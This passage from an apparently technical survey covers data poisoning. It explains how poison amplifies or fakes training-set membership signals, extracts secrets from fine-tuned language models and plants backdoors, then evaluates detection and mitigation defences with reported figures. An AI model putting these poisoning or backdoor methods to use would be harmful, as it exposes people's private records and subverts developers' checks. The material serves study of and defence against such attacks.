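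A single exposure made each token of a new document about 2% more likely on average. When the test used the matching model for comparison, its AUC was 0.77, but its TPR was only 3.8% at an FPR of 1%. If 2,000 of a million documents were members, it would correctly flag about 76 of them and wrongly flag nearly 10,000 others. Without a comparison model, no test had an AUC above 0.57. The test did better on short, formulaic posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, identifying 52% of them with the matching model and a threshold set for such posts alone.

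Evidence of training accumulates quickly over several documents or copies. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. For scientific papers from arXiv, the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate rose from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. The figures for repeated papers are rough because each rests on about 100 pairs. After the developer's full post-training, 89% of the average effect of a single exposure remained.

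A poisoner rarely relies on one ordinary document, so the weak signal of single documents does not show that language models resist poisoning. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents all contained the same trigger followed by gibberish, so in that respect they were more like repeated copies than 250 unrelated papers.

Banaei and colleagues also found that the tokens of arXiv papers held out of the training data became about 4% more likely. A paper's own inclusion in the training data added only about another 2%. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv, and those papers' combined effect on similar text was larger than each paper's effect on itself. Poisoning relies on this kind of combined effect. Still, making tokens 4% more likely is far from changing a model's answer, and it took tens of millions of tokens.

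A detectable example may also have little effect on a model's output. In one of Hayes and colleagues' models, 713 of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores were members of the training set. Yet even for the easiest member to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the model to reproduce a 50-token passage.

Model size affects membership inference and poisoning in partly similar ways. When Hayes and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 8.3 million texts, the membership inference attack LiRA worked better on the larger ones. This trend disappeared when they increased the amount of text along with model size, as developers usually do. LiRA's AUC was then 0.70 at 85 million parameters, 0.55 at 489 million and 0.65 at 604 million. Bowen and colleagues used a fixed fine-tuning set and found that most of their poisoning attacks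 also tended to work better on larger models.

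## Poisoning that exposes or disguises training-set membership

An attacker who can add examples to a training set can use them to find out whether someone else's example, the target, is also in it. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) studies this by changing the membership game so that the attacker adds poisoned examples before training and then queries the trained model as usual. The poisoned examples are meant to increase the target's influence on the model.

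### A vote that gives the target away

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives a new input the most common label among the k stored examples closest to it. Suppose a hospital uses one with k = 3 to predict from medical records whether patients need surgery. An attacker has one patient's record, whose correct label is "surgery", and wants to know whether the hospital trained on it. Without poisoning, the three closest records might all be labelled "surgery" whether or not the patient's own is among them, so the attacker would learn nothing from the prediction.

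The attacker adds three poisoned records: a copy of the target labelled "surgery", a copy labelled "no surgery", and a slightly altered copy labelled "no surgery". The altered copy is closer to the target than any other patient's record is.

| Is the patient in the training set? | Labels of the three closest records | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Surgery (the patient's own record), surgery (copy), no surgery (copy) | Surgery |
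| No | Surgery (copy), no surgery (copy), no surgery (altered version) | No surgery |

The patient's record, if it is in the training set, breaks the tie between the two copies, so a single query reveals with certainty whether it is there. Tramèr and colleagues prove that the method works for any odd k, and that for some examples an attacker who does not poison the data can do no better than guess.

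Adding several correct copies of the target would not reveal its membership. With two correct copies, the classifier predicts "surgery" whether or not the patient's own record is present. In Feldman's terms, the record's memorisation score is 0 with the correct copies and 1 with the tie-breaking poison.

### Mislabelled copies in neural networks

Training a neural network involves too much randomness for a single example to be a perfect tie-breaker. Tramèr and colleagues instead add several copies of the target image, all with the same wrong label. These copies make the model give the right label a low probability, while the correctly labelled original, if it is in the training set, strongly raises that probability. As with clean-label backdoors, the original's effect is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the right label. The effect is nearly 5,000 times as strong at p =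 2% as at p = 99.98%, where it is almost zero.

One target was a picture of a ship. Without poison, models gave the right label a probability of 99.99% to 100% if they had trained on the picture and 99.98% to 100% if they hadn't, so the two groups overlapped almost completely. With 16 mislabelled copies in the training data, the range was 0.4% to 28.5% for models that had trained on the original and 0% to 2.4% for those that hadn't, so any probability above 2.4% pointed to membership.

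The full experiment targeted 250 random CIFAR-10 images. The researchers trained 128 models, each on a random half of the 50,000 images plus the poison, and attacked each model in turn using the others as shadow models for the likelihood-ratio test. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test identified 7% of members when there was no poison and 59% when the training data included eight poisoned copies of each target. On CIFAR-100, poisoning raised the share of members identified from 22% to 69%. Without poison, an attacker who identified half of the CIFAR-10 members would also wrongly flag 24% of non-members. With poison, that share would fall to 0.05%.

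Eight poisoned images are about 0.03% of a model's training set, but attacking all 250 targets at once took up to 4,000 and lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 88%. The attacker can use a similar-looking image instead of the exact target, which reduced the true-positive rate by less than a factor of 1.6. The copies must all share one wrong label. When each had a different one, the models spread their probability almost evenly over the classes, and the membership test did worse than it did without poisoning.

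Poisoning harms the privacy of ordinary examples most. For the 5% of images whose membership was hardest to infer, adding four mislabelled copies of each image to the training set raised the attack's true-positive rate from 0.1% to 43%. For the easiest 5%, which were mostly unusual or already mislabelled, the rate was 73% without poisoning and hardly changed with it. An ordinary photograph's membership is hard to infer because the model would classify it correctly even without training on it, and the mislabelled copies remove that protection. An audit of an unpoisoned model can therefore seriously underestimate the risk to a typical person.

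The poison also reduces the computation the attack needs. With 16 mislabelled copies, the right label has a low probability for every target, so the attacker no longer needs shadow models to correct for difficulty. A single threshold for all targets identified 43% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Without poison, the same threshold did no better than guessing.

### Unknown attributes and secret numbers

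Similar poison can reveal what a training example contains. Tramèr and colleagues trained a network on census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and assumed that an attacker knew everything about a person except their gender. The attacker adds male and female versions of the person's record to the training data, both with the wrong income label. The true record then noticeably changes the model's loss on one of the two versions. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 30% of the women with 16 poisoned records per person, compared with 1% for an earlier attack without poison. Part of that improvement came from adding shadow models. The unpoisoned attack was also worse than guessing gender from the person's other details, so poisoning made the model leak gender when it had not measurably done so before.

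For language models, the researchers hid six-digit numbers in a small Wikipedia dataset, each after a known passage of text, and trained small versions of GPT-2. The attacker ranks all million possible numbers by how likely the model finds them. The measure of success is

exposure = log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(rank of the true number),

so each extra bit halves the number of guesses. Poisoning consisted of repeating the known passage with a wrong ending, which makes the model expect that ending and increases the influence of the true number. With 64 repetitions, average exposure rose from 7.4 to 9.2 bits. It reached 11.4 bits when the attacker could also choose an unusual passage to precede the secret, and the median number of guesses fell from 9,018 to 230. These figures all involve shadow models. Without them, poison alone raised exposure from 3.1 to 7.3 bits, about as much as shadow models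 did alone.

### Attacks on a whole class or dataset

A targeted attack requires the attacker to know whom to look for. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, instead tried to expose every training example of one class. The attacker collects other pictures of that class, for example aeroplanes, and gives them random wrong labels. The clean and poisoned pictures share the general features of aeroplanes, so the model has to rely on details of individual pictures to tell them apart. With 10,000 clean training images and 1,000 poisoned ones, the AUC for inferring membership among aeroplanes rose from 0.69 to 0.93, though this average is a poor measure of how many members an attacker can identify with near certainty.

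They also designed a clean-label version for victims who train a new classifier on a known feature extractor. It uses feature collision to alter correctly labelled pictures of other things so that their features resemble those of aeroplanes, and the classifier in effect trains on mislabelled aeroplanes.

Tramèr and colleagues also tried to expose all of another party's data. Two hospitals might train a model together using secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method for computing a joint result without sharing their records. In the experiment, each party supplied 12,500 CIFAR-10 images, and the dishonest one gave all of its images the same label. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of the honest party's training images that the test identified rose from 9% to 16%. The false-positive rate needed to find half of them fell from 24% to 3%.

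This effect is much weaker than a targeted attack's, and it took half of the training data. But the dishonest party follows the protocol exactly and only chooses its own input. The cryptography hides the records during the computation but does not limit what the finished model reveals.

### Models that return only a label

Many services show only a model's decision, such as whether a bank has approved a loan, and not the probabilities behind it. Membership tests for such models usually measure how far an input must change before the label does, which can take thousands of queries. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2023) report in *Chameleon* that one such test identified only 1.1% of CIFAR-10 members at a false-positive rate of 1%, and none after they added mislabelled copies of the target, as in *Truth Serum*. The copies had lowered the probability of the right label so far that models gave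 the wrong label whether or not they had trained on the target. An attacker who saw probabilities, rather than only labels, could still have noticed a difference between, say, 10% and 1% for the right label.

They solve this by choosing the number of copies separately for each target. The attacker trains several models without the target, adding mislabelled copies one at a time until these models start to misclassify it. Models trained on the target lose confidence more slowly, so they still tend to classify it correctly at that point. This restores the tie-breaker from the nearest-neighbour example. The attacker then uses 64 queries to get the labels of the target and some similar images. Chaudhari and colleagues report true-positive rates up to 17.5 times those of earlier label-only tests at a false-positive rate of 1%.

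These tests can also be improved without poison. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) uses a single query. It alters the image just enough to fool substitute models, then checks whether the real model still gives the right label, which is more likely if that model trained on the image. On CIFAR-100, its true-positive rate was at least seven times that of earlier label-only tests at the same false-positive rate of 1%.

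### Pretrained models that leak later data

An attacker who can't reach the private data may be able to tamper with the model that the victim fine-tunes on it. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) assume that the attacker publishes an altered checkpoint, the victim fine-tunes it on clean data, and the attacker then queries the fine-tuned model. This is model poisoning, but the aim is the same as in *Truth Serum*. The attacker has a list of possible members and wants fine-tuning to affect those in the data very differently from those that aren't.

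For CLIP, the attacker trains the checkpoint to minimise

αL(other data) − (1 − α)L(targets),

where L is the average loss and α sets the balance between keeping the model useful and strengthening the attack. The minus sign raises the loss on the targets. Fine-tuning then lowers it sharply for the targets in the victim's data and less for the rest.

The same change helped much less with language models, perhaps because their loss is hard to raise as far. Wen and colleagues therefore replaced the minus sign with a plus, so that the checkpoint memorises every target in advance. Fine-tuning then reinforces the memorisation of targets in the victim's data, while the model gradually forgets the others. The table gives the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

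| Model and fine-tuning data | Loss on targets before fine-tuning | Original checkpoint | Altered checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | Raised | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | Raised | 5.9% | 16.4% |
| CLIP, ImageNet | Raised | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-Neo, invented personal details | Lowered | 24.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-Neo, records from a privacy dataset | Lowered | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| ClinicalBERT, medical notes | Lowered | 2.4% | 93.3% |

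The altered models performed about as well as the originals after fine-tuning, so the victim would have had little reason to suspect them. The attack also exposed personal records that weren't on the attacker's list, with a true-positive rate of about 66% in the privacy dataset. But these language models had only about 100 million parameters, and each personal record in the GPT-Neo tests appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data. With LoRA fine-tuning, the attack raised the true-positive rate for the privacy dataset from 2% to 33%, but with a version of LoRA that stores the model in 4-bit precision, the rate rose only from 1.6% to 4.9%.

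Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Forget to Flourish*, object that lowering the loss makes the model overfit non-members too. They instead raise the loss on noisy versions of the targets, stopping before the model's general ability suffers. This made membership inference and text extraction more successful on Llama 2 7B and GPT-Neo 1.3B in almost all of their tests. Raising the loss can therefore work on language models as it does on CLIP, although simply raising it on the exact targets worked poorly.

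### Poisoned fine-tuning data in newer language models

Two studies from 2026 poisoned the fine-tuning data of larger language models and recovered text that the attacker had never seen. Recovering unseen text is harder than membership inference, where the attacker already has the example.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, consider a company that fine-tunes a model on questions and answers from its users. One user, the attacker, contributes examples that teach the model to produce a question about any subject it is given, hoping it will later reveal other users' questions in the same way. The researchers added 100 such examples to 5,040 ordinary ones from two collections of mathematics and coding problems. The table gives the share of other users' questions that the attacker recovered almost word for word.

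| Model | OpenMathInstruct, no poison | OpenMathInstruct, poison | AceReason, no poison | AceReason, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.8% | 6.5% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3% | 2.8% | 1.9% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1.9% | 4.5% | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.4% | 8.4% | 1.8% | 2.6% |

The increase ranges from almost nothing to more than threefold, with no clear pattern by model size. Fifty poisoned examples sometimes worked as well as 100 or 200. The same number of poisoned examples worked about equally well in fine-tuning sets of different sizes, similar to what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors. When the attacker could only chat with the company's existing model, which wrote the questions and answers, the rate for the 14-billion-parameter model rose only to 3.5% on OpenMathInstruct.

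*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on particular secrets, such as the social security number in a sentence about a named person. The attacker knows the form of the sentence but not the number, and uses gradient matching to make poisoned examples that raise the model's loss on wrong numbers in that sentence. Training on the victim's own data lowers the loss on the right number, leaving it as an isolated low point. The researchers targeted 100 secrets at once and counted how often the model gave the correct number a probability above 50%. This happened for at most 1% of the secrets without poisoning, but with poisoning it happened for 54% to 76% in models with 82 to 355 million parameters and 98% to 100% in Llama models with up to 13 billion.

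The attack worked best with 100 poisoned examples per secret. Fifty had very little effect in a test on one secret, and 500 or more weakened the attack. The victim trained for 20 passes through the data, which encourages memorisation, and a leak this severe is much less likely after a single pass. The attacker also had a substitute model with the same architecture as the victim's.

### What differential privacy guarantees

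Differential privacy limits how well an attacker can detect whether one example was in the training set, and poison doesn't weaken that limit. The guarantee covers every pair of datasets that differ in one example, including two that contain the same poison and differ only in the target. The usual cap on the true-positive rate therefore holds however effective the poison is. With δ = 0, the 59% true-positive rate in *Truth Serum* would be possible only if ε were at least about 6.4. The guarantee also holds for fine-tuning from a tampered checkpoint, as long as the attacker made the checkpoint without access to the private data.

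Differential privacy protects much better against these attacks than against ordinary poisoning, where its protection weakens with every poisoned example. Here, the protection depends on how often the target's own information appears in the training data. If a personal record occurs ten times, as in the GPT-Neo tests, the guarantee for that record weakens from ε, the level for a single example, to 10ε.

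Al Mamun and colleagues report a way around differential privacy, but their results don't show that the attack defeats it. DP-SGD stopped their poisoned model from generating the secret number, so they asked for the loss on many candidate numbers and ranked each by how much the loss rose when they changed some digits. The true number came first only in the two settings with the least noise, for which they list ε as infinite, which means there was no privacy guarantee. At ε = 10, its score was below the average for the false candidates. The experiment does show that clipping gradients and adding very little noise isn't enough to protect the secret.

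Less formal limits can fail in other ways. Tramèr and colleagues capped the loss of each example, which stops the correctly labelled target from influencing the model more as the amount of poison increases. The cap largely neutralised their targeted attack, and using more than one mislabelled copy then made the membership test worse. But the cap had little effect on membership inference without poison and none on the attack that used half of the data.

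### Poison that makes membership tests wrong

Poison can also mislead someone who runs a membership test in good faith. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker who changes the training data so that the test gives the wrong answer about a text, without changing whether that text is in the training set.

Whether a text belongs to the training set depends on what counts as a member. A model may have trained on a paraphrase of a sentence, or on a review that quotes it. Some researchers therefore count a text as a member if the training data contain anything close enough to it, such as a text that shares a run of seven tokens. But a membership test responds to whatever lowers the model's loss on the text, and no simple definition of closeness matches that exactly. To cause a false positive, the attacker takes a text close to the target and alters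 it until it just falls outside the definition, while the model still represents it in much the same way. To cause a false negative, the attacker alters an unrelated text until it just meets the definition.

The theorem in the paper concerns a test that gives each text a score and answers "member" above some threshold γ. Let m be the average score of the target when it is a member and n the average when it isn't. Adding up the test's advantage over guessing at all thresholds gives

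∫ (TPR − FPR) dγ = m − n,

by the same rule about averages that Ma and colleagues used for their limit on poisoning. Perfect poison would make a non-member score m and a member score n, so the advantage would become n − m, exactly the negative of what it was. Real poison imitates these scores with some error. If δ\* is the average error for the two kinds of poison together, then

(advantage without poison) + (advantage with poison) ≤ δ\*.

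Suppose that m is 0.8, n is 0.3 and δ\* is 0.1. The test has an advantage of 0.5 on clean data, and the strongest poison reduces it to −0.4 or lower, so members then score below non-members on average. For a poor test with an advantage of 0.05, the upper limit is +0.05, so the poison might not reverse it. A better test is therefore easier to reverse when δ\* is small, but the theorem doesn't show that δ\* is always small. Poison of this kind couldn't exist if the agreed definition of membership matched what the test responds to.

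Mangaokar and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models on 100,000 ordinary texts and 500 test texts (the members), and held out another 500 test texts (the non-members). They used one poisoned text for each member and ten for each non-member. The table shows the AUC for the 6.9-billion-parameter model on records of personal information. The loss test uses only the model's loss, and the reference test compares that loss with another model's.

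| What counts as a member | Loss test, clean | Loss test, poisoned | Reference test, clean | Reference test, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| A shared run of seven tokens | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Similar meaning | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Few edits apart | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.34 |

An AUC of 0.09 is far below the 0.5 of random guessing, so trusting the test would be worse than guessing. In all four rows, the reference test was the best on clean data and the worst under poisoning, as the theorem would suggest. None of the tests performed well even on clean data, though. The result for exact copies is also less serious than it looks, because the model had trained on ten close variants of each text that the test wrongly called a member.

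False negatives are harder to cause outside the laboratory. The experiment replaces the texts that make the target a member, whereas someone who posts on the web can only add texts. If an unaltered copy of a novel is in the training data, adding a misleading near-copy doesn't remove it.

### Membership tests as evidence

In a copyright dispute, the author may have both the most to gain from a false positive on a membership test and the best opportunity to cause one. An author could post altered passages that fall outside the agreed definition of a copy, wait for a company to train on them, and then present a positive test as proof that the company used the book. Fans who write summaries and imitations might cause false positives unintentionally. A positive result is therefore evidence that the training data contained something resembling the book, but it does not establish what that text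 was or who put it there.

Poisoning can also mislead tests that examine many passages together, which give much stronger signals than tests of a single passage. Mangaokar and colleagues used it against a test that combines the scores of a whole collection into a p-value, the probability of such a result if the model had not trained on the collection. Under the seven-token definition, poisoning lowered the p-value for a collection of non-members from 0.95 to below 0.001, which a court might take as near-certain proof that the model had trained on it. It raised the p-value for a collection of members from 0.007 to 0.999.

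Poisoning could also make an honest company appear to have lied to an auditor. Suppose the company says that it included data about a minority group in its training set. A saboteur among its data suppliers could have replaced those records with versions that satisfy the agreed definition but that the test does not detect.

Nobody has yet shown this in pretraining, where ten texts would have to influence a model trained on trillions of tokens. If ten were enough and could be posted as comments, each passage would need about 7,700 attempts, based on Graf and colleagues' estimate that 0.13% of attempts end up in a training corpus. An author with a few key passages in one book might manage that, but a stranger trying to discredit tests in general would struggle.

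The training data are better evidence than any test of the model. A company accused of copying can search its corpus for the book, and would find the altered passages and where they came from. The company must have kept the data and must let the other side or a court's expert check the search. If it refuses, the evidence has to come from testing the model. A secret planted in advance, like the random responses that Bouaziz and colleagues hid in their dataset, is then harder for a third party to fake than a high score for a published text, because nobody else knows what to imitate. It doesn't protect the company against a dishonest owner, who could plant the same secret in other places.

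## Detecting, removing and limiting the effects of poison

Developers can look for poison in their data before training, limit how much a few examples can change the model during training, or test and repair the finished model. Someone who downloads a model usually can't see its training data, so they can only test and repair it.

### Provenance and duplicates

The easiest checks to run use the file hashes and supplier records discussed earlier. They can reveal altered files and suspicious sources, but they don't examine what an example would teach the model, so they can't reveal poison from a trusted supplier.

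Deduplication stops attacks that insert many exact copies of one example. It probably wouldn't remove the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, which shared little text apart from the trigger.

### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

Other filters look for poison in the features of a network trained on the suspect data. Examples that share a trigger may form a separate group in these features, because the network learns to represent the trigger strongly. Activation clustering divides the examples of each class into two groups by their features and flags the smaller group. But a clean class can also fall into two groups, such as dogs seen from the front and from the side. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every such method needs some assumption about how poison differs from unusual clean data.

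Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each example by its position along the direction in which its class varies most. Let f(xᵢ) be the features of example i and m the average features of its class. The centred features f(xᵢ) − m form the rows of a matrix, and v is the top right singular vector of that matrix, which is the direction of greatest variation. The score is

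score(xᵢ) = ((f(xᵢ) − m) · v)².

The developer removes the highest-scoring examples from each class and trains again.

Suppose that a share ε of a class is poisoned and that the average features of the poisoned and clean examples differ by Δ. The covariance of the whole class is then

(1 − ε)Σ_c + εΣ_p + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ,

where Σ_c and Σ_p are the covariances of the clean and poisoned examples. The last term adds variation only along the line between the two averages. If it outweighs the ordinary variation, v points roughly along that line, and the poisoned examples get high scores because they lie far from the class average. Tran and colleagues prove that some threshold misclassifies less than a share ε of either group if neither group's variance exceeds σ² in any direction and

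‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

The averages have to be about 7.7σ apart when 10% of the class is poisoned, and about 77σ apart when 0.1% is. The method can work when this condition fails, but the guarantee gets weaker as poison gets rarer.

The researchers tested the filter on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images containing a trigger to a class of 5,000 images. In the 16 settings of their main results, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 74% and 99.9% before filtering. The filter left at most 57 poisoned images in any setting, and after retraining the ASR was within one percentage point of an unpoisoned network's. The filter failed when they applied it to pixels instead of features.

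The developer must guess the maximum number of poisoned examples, and the filter removes one and a half times that number from each class. If one unknown class contained 250 poisoned images and the developer guessed that number correctly, the filter would remove 375 images from each of the ten classes. At least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed images would be clean.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same score to models of code. The method works less well when the poison resembles clean data. Saha and colleagues tested it on their hidden-trigger attack, using 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. They specified which class was poisoned and set the method to flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned images, and at best it found almost half.

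### Recent data filters

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, filter captioned pictures before anyone trains a model on them. They reason that a small amount of poison has to repeat something to have an effect, such as a phrase or a link between one kind of picture and a target word. Their filter looks for signs of this repetition using existing image and text encoders. One of its six measures is

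S(i) = (1/k) Σⱼ sim(captionᵢ, captionⱼ),

where j runs over the k pictures most similar to picture i. A low value means that similar-looking pictures have captions with different meanings. Other measures count how often a phrase occurs and test whether deleting it would make a caption fit its neighbours better. The filter looks for examples near the top of several rankings and decides from the data how many to remove.

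Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. Afterwards, the attack success rate (ASR), or an equivalent measure, was at most 1% for 13 attacks, though one of the 19 had hardly worked to begin with. Removing most of the poison didn't always stop the attack. For one attack, the filter found 91% of the poison, but the ASR rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test of that attack, removing only the poison that the filter had found left an ASR of 79%, while removing all the poison left 1.6%.

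The filter also missed the poison in one attack at all four poison rates below 5% that Li and colleagues tested. It removed 5–10% of the examples from unpoisoned datasets with a single source, and 20% from a mixture of sources. In one case, an attacker who knew how the filter worked could reduce its recall to 13%, which raised the ASR from 1.6% to 16.5%.

SAGE, the filter that Han and colleagues propose, starts from a few examples that an expert has already checked. In the main tests these were two clean images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and two poisoned images. A network trained on a different dataset measures the similarity sᵢⱼ between each unchecked image i and each checked image j. The estimated probability that image i is poisoned is

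pᵢ = Σⱼ gⱼe^(κsᵢⱼ) / Σⱼ e^(κsᵢⱼ),

where gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and κ sets how much the closest matches count. If κ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to the two poisoned images and 0.5 to the 20 clean ones, p is about 85%. The filter removes images with a p of at least 50%.

Against three targeted clean-label attacks, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average in every setting. It also removed about 270 to 510 clean images (at most about 1%), and the attack success rate afterwards was between 0% and 5%. EPIC, a filter that needs no checked examples, also reduced the attack success rate to 5% in one of these settings, but it discarded about 20,000 of the 50,000 images.

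Backdoors were harder to remove. The table gives the ASR after each filter, with clean accuracy in brackets. The attacks poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 without changing any labels. Narcissus uses an optimised trigger, while the three Wicked attacks use fixed triggers and choose which images to poison. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures, and FLARE looks for unusual activations in all layers.

| Attack | No filter | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE | SAGE |
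|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% (95.2%) | 4.3% (90.2%) | 12.4% (90.5%) | 4.5% (53.6%) | 13.1% (92.8%) |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% (94.7%) | 89.2% (94.7%) | 89.6% (94.3%) | 7.0% (55.1%) | 27.2% (94.9%) |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% (94.7%) | 93.8% (94.5%) | 56.1% (94.3%) | 10.2% (45.9%) | 46.2% (94.7%) |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% (94.5%) | 93.8% (94.1%) | 76.1% (94.0%) | 7.2% (49.4%) | 34.0% (94.0%) |

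Activation clustering nearly eliminated one backdoor but had no real effect on the other three, so a defense's success against one attack is weak evidence that it will work against another. FLARE reduced the attack success rate the most but ruined the model. SAGE offers the best compromise here, but it needs two confirmed poisoned examples from the same attack, which a developer is most likely to have after an incident.

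Filters that check examples one at a time are also poor at detecting traits that no single example shows. Some covert preferences have passed every data filter researchers tried.

### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the effect of poison without detecting it. The method divides the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote on every prediction. A fixed function of each example's content determines its part, so adding an example can't move any others to a different part.

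Each added or removed example therefore changes only one part and at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, r changes can't reverse the result as long as

2r < n₁ − n₂.

Suppose 1,000 models vote on an image, with 620 votes for "stop sign", 300 for "speed limit" and the rest for other classes. The lead is 320, so an attacker needs at least 160 poisoned examples to force a tie at 460 votes each. The method breaks ties in favour of the class with the lower index, so it tolerates 160 poisoned examples if "stop sign" has the lower index and 159 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as a removal and an addition, which halves these limits.

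The guarantee holds for any poison, but only if training is exactly repeatable, so Levine and Feizi fix the random seeds and the order of the examples. The guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger does not already fool the models when they are trained on clean data (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023).

Splitting the training data into more parts lets the method tolerate more poison but leaves each model less data to learn from. For handwritten digits, the method guaranteed the predictions on at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed examples. For CIFAR-10, the same guarantee covered only nine, far fewer than the 500 poisoned images used in many attacks. If the attacker can change only labels, each model can safely use all the images as unlabeled data, which raises the CIFAR-10 limit to more than 300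 flipped labels.

Better methods may not raise these limits much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to get a prediction right, no defence can tolerate much more than N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. Voting comes within a constant factor of this limit if the models that vote learn from as few examples as possible. The conjecture has not been proved in general.

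Voting is poorly suited to large language models. To tolerate 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 500 models, even if they all agreed. Dividing the 260 billion tokens of Souly and colleagues' largest dataset among 500 models would give each 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion. All 500 models would also have to run and vote on every token of each answer.

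Voting would also remove rare knowledge. If only ten documents mention a fact, at most ten of the 500 models can learn it, and the others will outvote them just as they would outvote ten models trained on poisoned documents. Differential privacy, which also limits each example's effect, protects less as the number of poisoned examples grows.

### Rebuilding a trigger from the model

A language model may have memorised some of its poison, which gives a defender without the training data a way to find it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this to scan models whose files are available. They give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often reproduce training examples in response, including poisoned ones with the trigger. The scanner collects pieces of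 text that keep recurring and tests each as a possible trigger x by calculating

L(x) = γA + δH + ζD,

averaged over several ordinary prompts. A is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate, meaning how much information the model carries from the candidate to those tokens. H measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, and D is the scaled log-likelihood of its normal answer once the candidate is present. The weights γ, δ and ζ balance the three. Triggers tend to score low on all three measures, because the model processes them almost separately from the prompt, becomes more certain of its output, and abandons its normal answer. The scanner adds the ten lowest-scoring candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers change as a backdoor would change them.

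The detection method found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and five of six that produced insecure code, in models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It flagged none of 13 clean models in a test that the researchers report only for fixed outputs. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. In three of the five missed fixed-output cases, pieces of the target sentence scored better than the trigger. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the candidates.

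The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. But half of the fine-tuning examples in these tests were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the poison. The results don't show that the scanner would find a backdoor planted by 250 documents in a huge pretraining dataset.

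Microsoft, where Bullwinkel and colleagues work, says that the scanner works best for fixed outputs and may miss triggers planted to identify a model. The researchers didn't test triggers that vary with the context. The scanner also has no trigger to reconstruct when a bias doesn't depend on one.

### Searching for a known behaviour

A defender who knows which behaviour to worry about can try many inputs and see which ones cause it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters for testing this approach. The defender in these tests has the model but no training data and no clean copy.

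The most successful method added one candidate token at a time to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate (ASR). The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and among the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the trigger into the pool of about 24,000 candidates themselves. A trigger often stands out once the defender tries it, but a real defender might never try it, especially if it is a long phrase. Searches that used gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one. They instead found general jailbreaks, inputs that make a model ignore its restrictions whether or not it has a backdoor.

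Ranking first can also mean little, since in one safety classifier 97% of random tokens already caused the target behaviour. To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly a model's internal signal for refusing depends on the input and the parameters together. Planted triggers usually reduced this measure to below 80% of its normal value, while most jailbreaks did not. Their method section sets the cut-off at 70%, but their results use 80%, so the threshold may partly reflect the models they tested.

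CodeScan, described earlier, searches code models for insecure patterns. Yan and colleagues report that it detected all the poisoned models in its main tests and wrongly flagged an average of 7.4% of the clean ones. BAIT, an older scanner designed for ordinary text, flagged 70% of the clean code models. Where an outside standard exists, a defender can also check a model's answers against it, as the medical knowledge-graph program does.

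An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations and estimates whether the model is about to misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite 2024 research by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic in which simple probes accurately distinguished a backdoored model's harmful behaviour from its normal behaviour, but object that a defender would need prompts that activate the backdoor. This is a serious problem for someone checking a model before release, but it matters less when a probe monitors a model in use, because the attacker supplies the trigger and the probe can react to it.

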